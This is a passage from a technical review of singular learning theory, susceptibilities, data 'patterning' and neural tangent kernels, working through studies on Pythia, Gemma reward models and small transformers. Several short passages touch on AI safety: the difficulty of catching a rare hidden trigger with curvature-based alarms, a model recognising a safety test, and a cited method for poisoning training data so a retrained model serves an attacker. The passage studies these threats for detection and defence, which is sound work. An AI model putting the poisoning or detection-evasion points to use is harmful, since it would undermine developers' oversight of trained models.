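Physicists call this equipartition, the rule that thermal noise gives each direction of motion a fixed share of energy. If the loss rises as u² and the pull is weak, the average u² over the draws is 1/(2τ), so the direction adds 1/2 to the estimate. If the loss rises as u⁴, the average u⁴ is 1/(4τ) and the direction adds 1/4. These values match those from the volumes. With n = 5,475 predictions, τ is 636, so a rise of 0.02 in the average loss would give an estimate of about 12.7.

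Lau and colleagues generate the draws with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). Each step moves the weights a little down the slope of the loss on a random batch, pulls them slightly towards w*, and adds random noise. A draw takes about as much computation as a step of ordinary training.

They tested the method on deep linear networks with up to 100 million weights, and the estimates agreed closely with the exact values of λ, which the mathematician Miki Aoyagi had worked out. Exact values are known for few other networks. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) lists them for a handful of families and derives only an upper limit for its own, more general case. For most networks, researchers can therefore compare estimates with each other but can't check them against the true value.

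Comparisons can still be informative. Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18, a standard image classifier, with different learning rates, batch sizes and amounts of momentum (a setting that carries part of each step over into the next). Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all gave a lower estimated λ and better accuracy on new images. The training loss reached zero in most of these runs, so it could not have revealed the difference.

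### Steps in the loss and the induction circuit

The first attempts to follow training with λ used small models. In 2023 Chen and colleagues tracked the loss and λ while training the toy model of superposition. Lau and colleagues describe the two curves as staircases running in opposite directions, with λ rising when the loss dropped. Each more accurate solution therefore had less freedom. This is the same tradeoff as between A and B, but here it happened step by step during a single run of SGD.

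Jesse Hoogland and colleagues followed small transformers in the same way. The estimated λ changed at the same time as known events in the models' development, including the formation of in-context learning, the ability to use patterns in the current text that the model never saw in training.

The best-understood mechanism for in-context learning is the induction circuit, in which attention heads in two layers work together to continue a repeated sequence. Suppose a story mentions "Kestrel Harbour" and later reaches the word "Kestrel" again. A head in the earlier layer has already marked each position with the word that came before it, so "Harbour" carries the mark "Kestrel". A head in the later layer finds the position whose mark matches the current word and raises the probability that "Harbour" comes next. The circuit works even for names that never appeared in the training data, because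 it copies them from the text.

Weights that used to have no effect must take fairly specific values to do this job, which is one reason to expect a change in λ. But Barez and colleagues point out that the evidence is largely retrospective. Researchers computed λ, found where it changed, and matched the changes to events they already knew about. A curve with several bends and a model with several known stages offer many chances for a match.

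### A test on bracket matching

Researchers have since applied λ and related measures to much larger language models, but without an independently identified circuit to compare the results with. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) supplied one in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*. They used Pythia-1B, an open language model with about a billion weights, whose developers released 154 checkpoints (copies saved during training). The model has 16 layers, each with eight attention heads and one block of ordinary neurons, for a total of 144 components.

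The task was to close brackets in the right order. After "( [", for example, the only correct closing bracket is "]". At the end of training, the model's top prediction was the right closing bracket 59.5% of the time. Most of its errors were opening brackets, which the rules usually allowed at that point. When Ji and colleagues considered only the four closing brackets, the model ranked the right one first 86% of the time.

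Ji and colleagues first looked for the circuit by intervening on the network, without using geometry. They found 26 components that read the brackets, keep track of which are open, determine which type must close next, and output it. Removing the directions that tracked the open brackets lowered accuracy from 61.4% to 14.8%. Removing the same number of random directions left it at about 60%.

They then compared a causal and a geometric measurement for every component at every checkpoint. For the causal measurement, they set the component's output to zero and measured how far the model's predictions moved. For the geometric measurement, they changed the component's weights slightly and measured the same movement. The Fisher information matrix describes the effect of small weight changes. It contains the curvature of the loss in each direction, with the checkpoint's own predictions as the target,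 and its trace adds up the curvatures over all directions.

The two measurements partly agreed. At the last checkpoint, the rank correlation between estimated λ and causal effect across the 144 components was 0.64 (1 would mean identical order and 0 no relation). Ji and colleagues also compared the changes in Fisher trace and causal effect from one checkpoint to the next. They adjusted for the model's loss, the size of the weights and the training step, and the resulting partial correlations had a median of 0.51 and were positive for 97% of the components. For the levels rather than the changes, the median was only 0.15.

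### What the whole model shares

A value of 0.51 might mean that a component's geometry follows its role. To check this, Ji and colleagues paired each component's geometry with the median causal effect of all components.

| Geometric quantity | Correlation with the component's own effect | Correlation with the median effect |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher trace (sum of all curvatures) | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Number of constrained directions | 0.40 | 0.13 |
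| Curvature for scaling the output up or down | 0.97 | 0.12 |

All values are for changes between neighbouring checkpoints, and the last two rows also adjust for the trace. Each component's trace follows the typical component almost as well as it follows its own. The match is slightly better for the 26 circuit components (0.56) than for the other 118 (0.49). Pairing the trace with a randomly chosen other component gave 0.26, and 82% of components did better with their own effect than with a typical mismatched one, so some of the signal is specific to the component. But most of it shows when the model is changing and little about where.

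The second row of the table is the closest to what λ means in theory. It comes from the λ estimate at a high inverse temperature. For a loss that is purely quadratic, with draws of typical size r, a direction of curvature μ adds

½ · τr²μ / (1 + τr²μ)

to the estimate. The direction adds 0.05 if τr²μ is 0.1, 0.25 if it is 1, and nearly 0.5 if it is 100. At low τ the sum is therefore proportional to the trace, and at high τ it counts the directions that the data constrain.

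This count failed inside the circuit, where it mattered most. Its correlation with causal change was only 0.09 there, compared with 0.47 outside. Ji and colleagues explain that a circuit component becomes more important by acting more strongly along directions that are already constrained. In a one-weight example, the output is sθ, the trained value of θ is 1, and the loss is ½s²(θ − 1)². Then λ is 1/2 for every s above zero, but setting θ to zero raises the loss by s²/2, which is 0.005 for s = 0.1 and 50 for s = 10.

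In Pythia-1B, the estimate also kept growing as τ rose, although in theory it should level off at λ. It grew about fourfold for every tenfold increase in τ, up to the highest setting in the main comparison, because the curvatures form a continuous range with no gap between constrained and free directions. Any single value of λ for such a component therefore depends on the measurement scale.

The third row makes sense because scaling a component's output down by 5% is a mild version of setting it to zero, so the curvature for that change should track the causal effect. Once Ji and colleagues adjusted for this curvature, the trace had almost no remaining relation to the causal effect (0.07). The curvature is useful to measure, but measuring it is closer to intervening on the component than to discovering something about the geometry of the loss.

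### What ordinary curvature explains

Singular learning theory is meant to capture more than curvature, because it also covers directions in which the curvature at the minimum is zero, such as those where the loss grows as u⁴. Ji and colleagues could test whether the information beyond curvature mattered by computing the estimate twice from the same draws, once with the true loss and once with its quadratic approximation.

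The draws stayed within a region where the model's predictions barely changed. When the draws moved a typical weight by about 2.5% of its usual size at the end of training, the average loss typically differed from its quadratic approximation by 0.04%. At a higher inverse temperature, the correction for everything beyond curvature was typically 0.03% of the estimate. So for these components, at these scales, the estimated λ adds almost nothing to the Fisher information. The theory still explains what the estimate counts, but a developer could compute the curvatures instead of sampling.

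The usual sampler, SGLD, gave very different results because it didn't stay in that region. Ji and colleagues ran it with standard settings on five components and on the whole model at four checkpoints, twice each. None of the 48 runs ended where the predictions were preserved. At the smaller of two step sizes, a typical weight had moved by about three times its usual size. The sampler had also partly retrained the model on the test strings, which pushed the average loss below its starting value. As a result, most estimates of λ were negative, which is impossible for the true value. Keeping the draws inside the region took a pull roughly 7,000 times stronger than the standard one, which overwhelmed the loss, so the draws contained no information about it.

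This is a serious problem for λ estimates on models of this size, though the evidence comes from one model and a small batch of text. It doesn't show that the earlier estimates on small transformers had the same fault, and the sampler did match the exact values in deep linear networks.

SGLD estimates may still be informative when the sampler leaves the region it is meant to explore. In a separate set of runs where this also happened, the estimates tracked the model's growing ability to represent the distance to the last open bracket, with a partial correlation of 0.46. None of the local measurements did. But the correlation between changes at neighbouring checkpoints was only 0.02, so the estimates tracked a slow trend and would not have been useful for timing.

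In the main comparison, the final correlation of 0.64 fell to 0.16 on brackets in ordinary text, although that test scored only 177 closing brackets. The correlations also depended on how Ji and colleagues scaled the random changes to the weights. With changes of equal absolute size for every weight, the two correlations were 0.86 and 0.56. The scaling would not affect the true λ, but it does affect an estimate made at a finite distance from the trained weights.

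### Use as an alarm during training

Developers could compute the Fisher trace at each checkpoint on a fixed set of inputs, without knowing any circuit in advance. The result of 0.51 remains after adjusting for the loss, so the trace provides information beyond the loss curve that developers already watch. If the trace changed suddenly, they could save the checkpoint and run more tests. The signal is largely common to all components, so a single number for the whole model might work nearly as well as 144 separate ones, and would take less computation.

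Such an alarm would detect a change as it happened or afterwards. Ji and colleagues compared changes over the same interval, usually 1,000 training steps, and did not test whether the geometry changed first. Barez and colleagues write that nobody has yet shown that λ can predict a transition before it occurs.

The alarm also could not identify what had changed, since curvature may rise both when a model learns to close brackets and when it learns to recognise a safety test. The location of the rise can mislead too. Late in training, the trace of nearly every component rose, but when Ji and colleagues separated the causes, most of the rise came from changes in earlier layers that altered the component's input. Changes in the component's own weights alone would have lowered the trace.

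Components that back each other up are even harder to assess. Suppose an output is a + b − ab and both weights are 1. Setting either weight to zero leaves the output at 1, so each seems unnecessary when measured alone, but setting both to zero reduces the output to 0. The eight attention heads in Pythia-1B's first layer behaved somewhat like this. Their summed traces correlated with the sum of the effects of removing each head separately (0.71), but barely with the effect of removing all eight together (0.03). Checking every pair of the 144 components would take 10,296 joint measurements, and checking larger groups would take far more.

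The choice of inputs matters most for dangerous behaviour. Suppose a hidden trigger appears once in a million tokens. A sample of 5,475 tokens, the number Ji and colleagues scored, has about a 0.5% chance of containing it. Without the trigger, the weights that produce the behaviour seem free to change without raising the loss. Even in a sample large enough to be representative, if losing the behaviour raised the loss on those rare tokens by 5, the average loss would rise by only 0.000005. For the behaviour to contribute about 1 to the estimate of λ, τ would have to be about 200,000, which requires about three million tokens. Developers would need far fewer if they filled the sample with inputs likely to contain the trigger, but they would first have to suspect what it was.

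## Can training data be chosen to produce a wanted internal structure?

The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures how tightly the training data as a whole constrain a network's weights. Susceptibility measures how a small change in the data would alter that constraint. Researchers first used susceptibility to find which parts of a network respond to which patterns in text. They have since used it to change the training data so that a chosen structure forms sooner, later or not at all.

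### From a magnet to a network

A magnet's susceptibility is the rate at which its magnetisation changes when someone applies a weak magnetic field. Let M be the sum of all the spins. A field of strength h adds −hM to the energy, and differentiating the Gibbs average of M gives

d⟨M⟩/dh = (⟨M²⟩ − ⟨M⟩²) / T

where angle brackets mean an average over the Gibbs distribution. The right-hand side is the variance of M divided by the temperature. A physicist can therefore predict how a magnet will respond to a weak field by watching it fluctuate without one. For example, a single free spin at T = 1 has a variance of 1, so a field of 0.1 should give it an average value of 0.1. The exact value is 0.0997. Any other property φ of the magnet responds at a rate equal to its covariance with M, divided by T.

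For a network, the weights replace the spins, and a shift in the training data replaces the field. The Gibbs distribution is the posterior, confined to the neighbourhood of the trained weights. Suppose developers shift a small fraction h of the training data onto one example x. The loss changes from L to L + h(ℓₓ − L), where ℓₓ is the loss on x. The average of a property φ of the weights then changes at a rate proportional to

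χₓ = −Cov(φ, ℓₓ − L)

The minus sign appears because weights with a high loss on x become less probable. Suppose three equally likely settings of the weights have φ = 1, 2 and 3, and ℓₓ − L = 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The covariance is −0.067, so the susceptibility is 0.067. Extra weight on x makes the third setting, where φ is highest, more probable, which raises the average φ.

To study one attention head, researchers define φ as the rise in loss when only that head's weights vary. The head's estimated LLC is the average of φ times the inverse temperature. Researchers use the same sampler as for the LLC, and record φ and the loss on every example at each draw. One set of draws covers all the examples, so they don't have to retrain the network for each one.

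### Pairs of data patterns and structures

The results form a response matrix χ, with a row for each part of the network and a column for each example or pattern in the data. Here is an invented case with two heads and two patterns:

| | Repeated phrases | Word endings |
|---|---|---|
| Head A | 3 | 1 |
| Head B | 1 | 3 |

The singular value decomposition splits this matrix into two pairs, each linking a change in the data to a change in the network. Raising repeated phrases and word endings by 1 each moves both heads by 4. Raising repeated phrases by 1 and lowering word endings by 1 moves head A by 2 and head B by −2. Every other change in the data is a mixture of these two.

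Wang and Murfet describe a real case that Garrett Baker and colleagues found in a transformer with 3 million parameters and 16 attention heads. The first pair accounted for 96% of the variation in the responses. The second accounted for 2%, but it linked repeated phrases to the induction circuit, which continues them. In a biology abstract, rare technical terms stood out only from their second appearance onwards. As in the invented case, each side of the pair was a contrast, between repeated phrases and word endings on one side and between the induction circuit and the rest of the model on the other. The link appeared in models trained from different random starts, but researchers already knew about the circuit and could recognise it.

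In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) looked for structures that nobody had named beforehand. They measured how the attention heads of Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million parameters, respond to 780,000 tokens in context, and grouped tokens with similar responses. This gave 510 interpretable clusters. One contains commas in lists of email addresses, and another contains words such as "thus" and "therefore". Decimal points and full stops at the ends of statements are the same token but fall into different clusters.

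The proposed explanation for the clusters is that the response to a token is a weighted sum of responses to the patterns that make it a likely continuation. Two tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons should therefore produce similar responses. But responses can also be similar because the model hasn't learned to distinguish two patterns. The explanation is still a hypothesis, because computing the patterns would require the true probability of every continuation in natural text.

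Half of the clusters matched a feature in sparse autoencoders trained on a larger model, Pythia-70M. The clustering method disturbs weights while autoencoders decompose activations, so a match is fairly good evidence that a cluster is real. The unmatched half could be structure that the autoencoders missed or an artifact of the clustering method. The clusters also stayed coherent in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, which makes it less likely that they are specific to one small model.

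According to Ji and colleagues, *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) extended related measurements to larger language models (Pythia, up to 6.9 billion parameters), but it relates the LLC to how far a network can be compressed and does not study susceptibilities. The largest published use of susceptibilities among these studies is on a reward model with 9 billion parameters.

### Running the calculation backwards

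In January 2026 Wang and Murfet proposed using the response matrix in reverse, which they call patterning. Apart from a constant factor, a small change dh in the data changes the measured structure by dμ = χ dh. If developers want a particular dμ, they can choose

dh = χ† dμ

where χ† is the pseudoinverse of χ. This gives the smallest change in the data that produces the target, or comes as close to it as possible. In the invented case, suppose the aim is to raise head A by 1 and leave head B alone. The target is half of (1, 1) plus half of (1, −1). Dividing these halves by their strengths, 4 and 2, gives dh = (0.375, −0.125), that is, more repeated phrases and slightly fewer word endings.

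When the target is the structure in a single pair, that pair's data pattern gives the change to make in the training data. Wang and Murfet therefore tried to control the induction circuit in the 3-million-parameter model by changing the training weight of the tokens picked out by the second pair. They multiplied the loss on the strongest of these tokens by 0, 1, 2 or 4 and trained four new models at each setting.

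Induction heads hardly formed with a multiplier of 0, and formed earlier than normal with 2 or 4. Models with normal weighting usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while those with a multiplier of 4 often had three. Removing the tokens also changed the responses to numbers and parts of words, and every altered weighting raised the loss on the original data.

The experiment confirms that the measurement finds data the circuit depends on. It is less impressive as a demonstration of control, because anyone who knew what induction heads do could have guessed that a model would not develop them without repeated phrases to learn from. A rule that searched the text for repeated phrases would have been a useful comparison. It would also have needed far less computation than measuring the susceptibilities, which took about 500 times as much as training the model.

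### Two ways to check brackets

The second experiment is a harder test because the data do not determine what the network should learn. Following earlier work by Li and colleagues, Wang and Murfet trained transformers to decide whether a string of up to 40 round brackets is correctly nested. The training set contained 100,000 correct and 100,000 incorrect strings, but left out incorrect strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, such as "))((". A network could get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by counting the brackets. On the withheld strings, a network that checks nesting scores close to 1, and one that counts scores close to 0.

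When two solutions have equal losses, the posterior favours the one with the lower LLC, so Wang and Murfet planned to find training examples that would raise one solution's LLC more than the other's. They took the three trained models that scored highest on the withheld strings and the three that scored lowest, and measured their susceptibilities to 1,024 training strings. When the two rows of the response matrix are uncorrelated and equally large, the pseudoinverse formula reduces to weighting each string by the difference between its two susceptibilities.

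Two kinds of string stood out. "Almost nested" strings, such as "(())))", are correct except for two extra closing brackets at the end, and should make nesting the more complex solution. "Almost equal" strings, such as "))()", have two extra brackets of one type, and at most points along the string there have been more closing than opening brackets so far. They should make counting the more complex solution. Both rules reject all these strings, so adding them to the training data gives a network no direct information about which rule is right.

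Wang and Murfet replaced some of the incorrect training strings with new strings of one kind or the other, then trained 100 models on each version of the data.

| Training data | Intended shift | Mean accuracy on withheld strings |
|---|---|---|
| Original | none | 0.310 |
| Extra "almost nested" strings | towards counting | 0.004 |
| Extra "almost equal" strings | towards nesting | 0.497 |

Some models fell between the two rules, so the means can't be read as the share of models that learned a given rule. In the second row, however, all 100 models learned to count. Both shifts went in the intended direction, which is good evidence that the susceptibilities carry information about what training will produce.

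The explanation held in only one of the two cases. The "almost nested" strings raised the LLC of the nesting solution and barely affected that of the counting solution, as planned. The "almost equal" strings were supposed to raise the LLC of the counting solution, but they lowered the LLC of both solutions, and more for nesting. Wang and Murfet suggest that their change to the data may have been too large for a theory that describes small changes. It was also much easier to push the models towards the wrong rule than towards the right one.

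Another difficulty is that Wang and Murfet used the withheld strings to find out which models had learned which rule. Anyone who has such strings could add them to the training data with the right labels, which would directly rule out the counting rule. Patterning would be more useful if a few known good and bad models were enough to choose the data, and if that data also worked for models whose flaws nobody had tested.

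### Correcting a reward model

*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) applied the method to reward models' preference for long answers. A reward model scores answers, and developers train language models to produce answers that score highly. The reward model learns from pairs of answers in which people or other models have judged one better. In open datasets the preferred answer is the longer one 56–63% of the time, and reward models exaggerate this into a strong preference for length.

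The researchers trained a reward model based on Gemma 2 9B on 74,508 pairs and tested it on the RM-Bench benchmark. In its easy comparisons the better answer is also longer or more heavily formatted, in its normal comparisons the styles match, and in its hard comparisons the worse answer has the more elaborate style. The rows of the response matrix were the losses on these three groups rather than internal parts. The researchers aimed to raise the easy loss and lower the other two. A second version split the groups by subject, giving 15 rows.

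| Accuracy (%) | Original data | 3-row target | 15-row target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 87.6 | 73.6 | 82.0 |
| Normal | 70.6 | 69.1 | 71.2 |
| Hard | 42.4 | 56.6 | 52.6 |
| RM-Bench overall | 66.9 | 66.4 | 68.6 |
| RewardBench 2 | 77.4 | 76.0 | 73.1 |

With three rows, the model became less biased, with the gap between easy and hard comparisons falling from 45 points to 17, but its overall accuracy did not improve. With 15 rows, it improved slightly on RM-Bench and got worse on RewardBench 2. Neither benchmark was an independent check, because the researchers used RM-Bench to define the targets and RewardBench 2 to help choose among them.

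The three-row version also reduced accuracy on easy comparisons from 96% to 52% for harmless questions that sound alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. The researchers traced much of this drop to 2,112 training pairs in which a full answer was preferred to a short refusal. The method had cut the average weight of these pairs to 0.27. Restoring their weights to 1 reduced the drop from 44 points to 13 and left the gain on hard comparisons intact. Because each weight belongs to a particular pair, developers can search the training data for the cause of a fault, which is harder to do after an ordinary change to a model's parameters.

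The same data weights raised accuracy on hard comparisons by 16 points in a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and 14 points in a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, but by only 3 points in Llama 3.1 8B. Developers might therefore compute weights on a small model and reuse them within its family. But reweighting has strong alternatives. SteerRM, which suppresses formatting features found by a sparse autoencoder, gained up to 13 points on hard comparisons without retraining. A reward model of similar size, trained on a new collection of 40 million pairs, reached 93.5% accuracy on hard comparisons.

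This is the most practical result so far, but it does not show that anyone chose an internal structure. The targets were benchmark losses, which models with different internal structures could reach.

### How this differs from influence functions

Statisticians have long used influence functions to estimate how a prediction would change if one training example counted for more. For a model with one weight, let c be the curvature of the loss, g the slope of the loss on the example and a the slope of the prediction. Counting the example more moves the minimum by an amount proportional to −g/c, so the prediction changes in proportion to −ag/c. With many weights, the calculation requires the inverse of the matrix of curvatures. This inverse takes a lot of computation for a large network, and it doesn't exist when the loss has zero curvature in some direction.

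The Bayesian influence function, which Kreer and colleagues developed for neural networks in 2025, replaces this inverse with a covariance over sampled weights. At inverse temperature nβ, the single weight has variance 1/(nβc), so the covariance is ag/(nβc). Multiplying by −nβ gives −ag/c again. The susceptibility of a single example is the same quantity, apart from a constant factor and the subtraction of the average loss.

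Sampling avoids division by zero only because the sampler also pulls the weights towards their trained values with strength γ, which changes the variance to 1/(nβc + γ). In the reward-model experiment, nβ was 300 and γ was 50,000, so for a quadratic loss the pull outweighs the data in any direction with curvature below about 167. In a very flat direction, the covariance is close to ag/γ, which can be computed from two slopes without sampling. Comparing the sampled weights with weights calculated from slopes alone would show how much the 2,000 GPU-hours of sampling added.

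Patterning and influence functions differ mainly in how researchers use them. Researchers usually apply influence functions to predictions, then select or discard examples. Patterning can also target properties of a network's internal parts, and it weights every example at once. Influence functions can also be used to work backwards from a wanted behaviour to the training data. Wang and colleagues cite Infusion, a 2026 method that edits a small fraction of the training documents so that a retrained model behaves as an attacker wants. Methods that help developers choose training data could therefore also help attackers poison it.

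### Large changes and unreachable targets

The formula is exact only for infinitesimal changes, and useful changes are much larger. In the reward model, the weight of a pair typically moved by 0.56 from its starting value of 1. The weight became negative for 5% of pairs, and the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs. They say that the theory gives the direction of the change, and that its success at this size is an experimental finding. The experiment also doesn't match the theory because the susceptibilities describe parameters close to those of a finished model, while the researchers retrain from the original starting point and may end up with a model far from the old one.

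Some targets can't be reached, however large the change in the data. If every entry of a two-by-two response matrix is 1, any change in the data moves both heads equally. The nearest possible result to a target change of (1, 0) is then (0.5, 0.5). Reweighting also can't add an example of good behaviour that the dataset lacks.

Targets that are barely reachable may be worse, because small errors in the matrix have larger effects. Suppose the matrix has 1 on the diagonal and 0.9 elsewhere. Moving head A by 1 without moving head B takes changes of 5.3 and −4.7. If the 0.9 entries should be 0.95, those changes move head A by only 0.76 and also move head B by 0.26. Such errors are likely in large models, because susceptibilities are estimated with the same kind of sampling that gave Ji and colleagues unreliable LLC estimates in Pythia-1B.

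### What a safety use would have to show

Wang and Murfet suggest that developers could one day aim for a model in which "no component should respond to deception patterns in the data". As stated, this target is too broad, because a model that did not respond to deception could not recognise a fraudulent email or warn a user about one. The target would have to separate recognising deception from practising it, and researchers would need to intervene on the model to show that the part they had measured contributes to the model's own deception.

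A fair trial could copy the design of the bracket experiment. Researchers would train reward models on data in which the true answer is always the one the rater believes, so that a model could learn to reward either truth or agreement. They would use a few models whose rule they knew to choose new data weights, then retrain and test on questions where the truth differs from the rater's belief. These test questions would not be used to choose the weights. A second group of models would get a few labelled examples of such questions instead of new weights. Patterning would have to beat this simpler method, or work where nobody could write the examples.

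The researchers would also have to report every run. In the bracket experiment, many models trained on data meant to favour nesting still counted instead, and a developer who trains one large model gets only one of those outcomes. Finally, the researchers would need to put the successful models through the later stages of ordinary training and test them again, since further data could undo the wanted structure.

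## Can a simpler description stand in for the whole network?

A network can have billions of weights, too many for anyone to follow individually, so theorists look for a much smaller set of quantities that gives the same predictions. One approach from physics treats a network's layers as infinitely wide, so that averages replace individual neurons. Another, renormalisation, removes detail in small steps and tracks which parameters still matter. A simpler description is useful for safety only if the detail it leaves out can't produce harmful behaviour.

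### Networks with very wide layers

Before training, the weights are random. Suppose a layer has N neurons and the weights leading out of it have mean zero and variance C/N. Each neuron in the next layer adds up N small random contributions, so its total input z is very close to normally distributed. For two inputs x and x′ to the network, all that remains to be known about layer l is its kernel Kₗ(x, x′), the average of z(x)z(x′) over the layer's neurons. A kernel measures how similar two inputs look to the network. The kernel of the next layer is

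Kₗ₊₁(x, x′) = C · ⟨φ(z) φ(z′)⟩

where φ is the neuron's fixed function. The brackets mean an average over normally distributed z and z′, whose variances and covariance come from Kₗ. No individual weight appears in the equation.

For ReLU neurons and a single input, half of the z values are negative and become zero, so the average of φ(z)² is half the average of z². Each layer therefore multiplies the mean squared signal by C/2. At C = 2 the signal keeps its strength. After 50 layers, it shrinks to about 0.5% of its original value at C = 1.8 and grows 117-fold at C = 2.2. The slopes that gradient descent uses shrink or grow in the same way, so deep ReLU networks train best when C starts near 2.

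The signals for different inputs also become more similar with depth. If two signals start out perpendicular, their cosine rises from 0 to 0.32, 0.49 and 0.60 over the first three ReLU layers. It keeps rising towards 1, so a very deep network of this kind barely distinguishes its inputs before training.

These results are exact only for infinitely wide networks. In a layer of 1,000 ReLU neurons with C = 2, the mean squared signal typically differs from its predicted value by 7%, and over 50 such layers the error grows to about 53%. With 100,000 neurons per layer, the error after 50 layers is only 5%. The accuracy of the infinite-width limit therefore depends on the ratio of depth to width.

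### The kernel that governs training

A different kernel describes how a network learns. Arthur Jacot and colleagues introduced it in 2018 as the neural tangent kernel (NTK):

Θ(x, x′) = Σ (slope of f(x) in w) × (slope of f(x′) in w)

Here f is the network's output and the sum runs over all its weights w. *Implicit Regularization via Neural Feature Alignment* (2020) calls these slopes tangent features. If gradient descent takes a small step of size η to correct an error e on the example x′, the output at x changes by about −ηe·Θ(x, x′). *Feature Learning and Signal Propagation in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) describes this as a dual view of training, in terms of changes in the network's function instead of its weights.

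For the two-weight network that computes abx, the kernel is (a² + b²)xx′. Suppose both weights are 1, the step size is 0.01, and the output at x′ = 1 is too low by 1. According to the kernel, the output at x = 3 should rise by 0.01 × 6 = 0.06. The actual step moves both weights to 1.01, which raises the output from 3 to 3.0603.

If the kernel stays fixed throughout training, the final network has a formula. For squared error and an output that starts at zero, it is

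f(x) = Σ Θ(x, xᵢ) (Θ⁻¹)ᵢⱼ yⱼ

where xᵢ and yⱼ are the training inputs and targets, the sum runs over i and j, and Θ⁻¹ is the inverse of the matrix of kernel values between training inputs. The kernel thus determines which of the many solutions that fit the data training will reach. In the earlier example of underspecification, a network predicts from two inputs, x₁ and x₂, that always agree in the training data. Its kernel is x₁x₁′ + x₂x₂′, which treats the two inputs alike, so training from zero gives each a weight of ½. The network ends up relying equally on the right input and the wrong one.

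The kernel also determines the order of learning. Suppose two training inputs each have a kernel value of 1 with themselves and 0.8 with each other. Their kernel matrix has eigenvalues of 1.8 for the sum of the two outputs and 0.2 for their difference. The network therefore learns what the two examples have in common nine times as fast as what separates them.

Simon and colleagues report that this theory accurately predicts the test performance of networks with a fixed kernel. They also cite recent evidence that a language model's kernel stays nearly fixed during fine-tuning. If that holds up, developers could measure the kernel before fine-tuning a model on narrow data and estimate which unrelated answers would change most. This would help them predict emergent misalignment.

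### Why the limit learns no new features

A wide version of the two-weight network shows why the kernel can stay fixed. Let

f(x) = (1/√N) Σ aᵢbᵢx

where the N pairs of weights start as random numbers of size about 1. The kernel averages aᵢ² + bᵢ² over all the pairs, so it is close to 2xx′ for every random start. To raise the output at x = 1 by 1, gradient descent has to move each weight by only about 1/(2√N), or 0.005 for N = 10,000. Ten thousand tiny changes add up to a new output, but the activation of each hidden neuron hardly changes.

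Theorists call such training lazy. A lazy network can only recombine the features that its random starting weights provide, so it may need far more examples than an ordinary network, as in the cubic problem that Rubin and colleagues used to study grokking.

Laziness comes from how the output scales with width. If we divide the sum above by N instead of √N, each weight has to move by about half its size, however wide the network is. The hidden activations then change too, and the network can learn features even at infinite width. Simon and colleagues repeat an experiment by Lénaïc Chizat and colleagues that shows the same contrast at ordinary width. They trained a network of 200 neurons to imitate one with three. When they multiplied its output by 0.1, its weights grew and lined up with the directions of the three neurons. The weights barely moved when they multiplied the output by 30, although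 the loss still fell.

A network can also learn some patterns lazily while it develops new features for others. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Zhenfeng Tu and colleagues on two-layer linear networks that can do this. Evidence that fine-tuning is lazy on average would therefore not rule out a new feature for one behaviour.

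### Theories in which the kernel changes

The simplest way to bring feature learning back is to correct the infinite-width result with terms that shrink as the width grows. Greenspan and colleagues summarise one such calculation from a textbook by Daniel Roberts, Sho Yaida and Boris Hanin. To the next order of approximation, a trained network's predictions are roughly those of the fixed-kernel formula with the starting kernel replaced by the average of the kernels before and after training. Such corrections work only while the kernel changes little.

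Adaptive-kernel theories allow large changes in the kernel by treating it as an unknown. The kernel determines the network's outputs, and the errors in those outputs determine how the kernel changes. Theorists look for a kernel that is consistent with its own effects, as the average spin had to be in the mean-field magnet. Blake Bordelon and Cengiz Pehlevan derived equations of this type that cover the whole course of training, and used them to study when features form in toy problems and on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs.

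Theorists distinguish two kinds of change in a kernel, rescaling and adaptation. In the example with two matching inputs, let the kernel be g₁x₁x₁′ + g₂x₂x₂′, with both g's starting at 1. The trained network then gives x₁ a weight of g₁/(g₁ + g₂), which is ½. Multiplying both g's by ten is rescaling and leaves this weight unchanged, while raising only g₁ to 9 is adaptation and increases the weight to 0.9. Greenspan and colleagues report a 2025 result by Rubin and colleagues that in linear networks, a theory with rescaling alone can give the right average output even when the kernel has adapted, but gets the variation around that average wrong. A theory can therefore match a network's average behaviour and still miss a change in its features.

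### Reading features from a trained network's kernel

One can compute the tangent kernel of any trained network, lazy or not. Each eigenvector of the kernel's matrix assigns a number to every input in the dataset, as a feature does. *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (Lin, 2025) tests whether the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues match features the network has learned. Lin, of PrincInt, calls this match a conjecture because the theory that inspired it covers only networks that learn no features.

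The first test was a small network that adds two numbers, a and b, modulo 29. It is known to represent numbers as waves with 14 frequencies, each with a sine and a cosine, so there are 28 waves in a. The eigenvalues dropped sharply after the first 56 eigenvectors and again after the next 56. The first 56 eigenvectors contained the waves in a and the waves in b, with an overlap of 27.5 out of a possible 28 for the waves in a. The next 56 contained the waves in a + b and a − b, with an overlap of 26.5 for a + b. Random vectors had an overlap of about 1.8.

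The first block exists before training, so it is not evidence of learning. Lin traces it to the architecture, because the first layer's part of the kernel is zero unless two inputs share a number. The second block is better evidence, because its overlap with the waves in a + b was small at the start and rose during training, fastest around the onset of grokking. In a small transformer that used only two frequencies, the top eigenvectors of the last layer's kernel matched those waves with an overlap of 3.97 out of 4.

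Language models are harder because the table of slopes is enormous. Lin estimates that a table for 1,000 inputs, 100 possible outputs and 100 million weights would take 40,000 gigabytes. Lin therefore used an iterative method that avoids storing the table, and computed 25 eigenvectors for each of the 18 layers of Gemma-3-270M using 1,024 short passages from simple children's stories. Lin then looked for 14 grammatical properties of the word the model was about to predict. For comparison, Lin tried principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which activations vary most.

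| Property of the next word | Best kernel eigenvector | Best PCA direction |
|---|---|---|
| Noun | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Plural | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Past tense | 0.957 | 0.951 |
| Third person | 0.84 | 0.86 |

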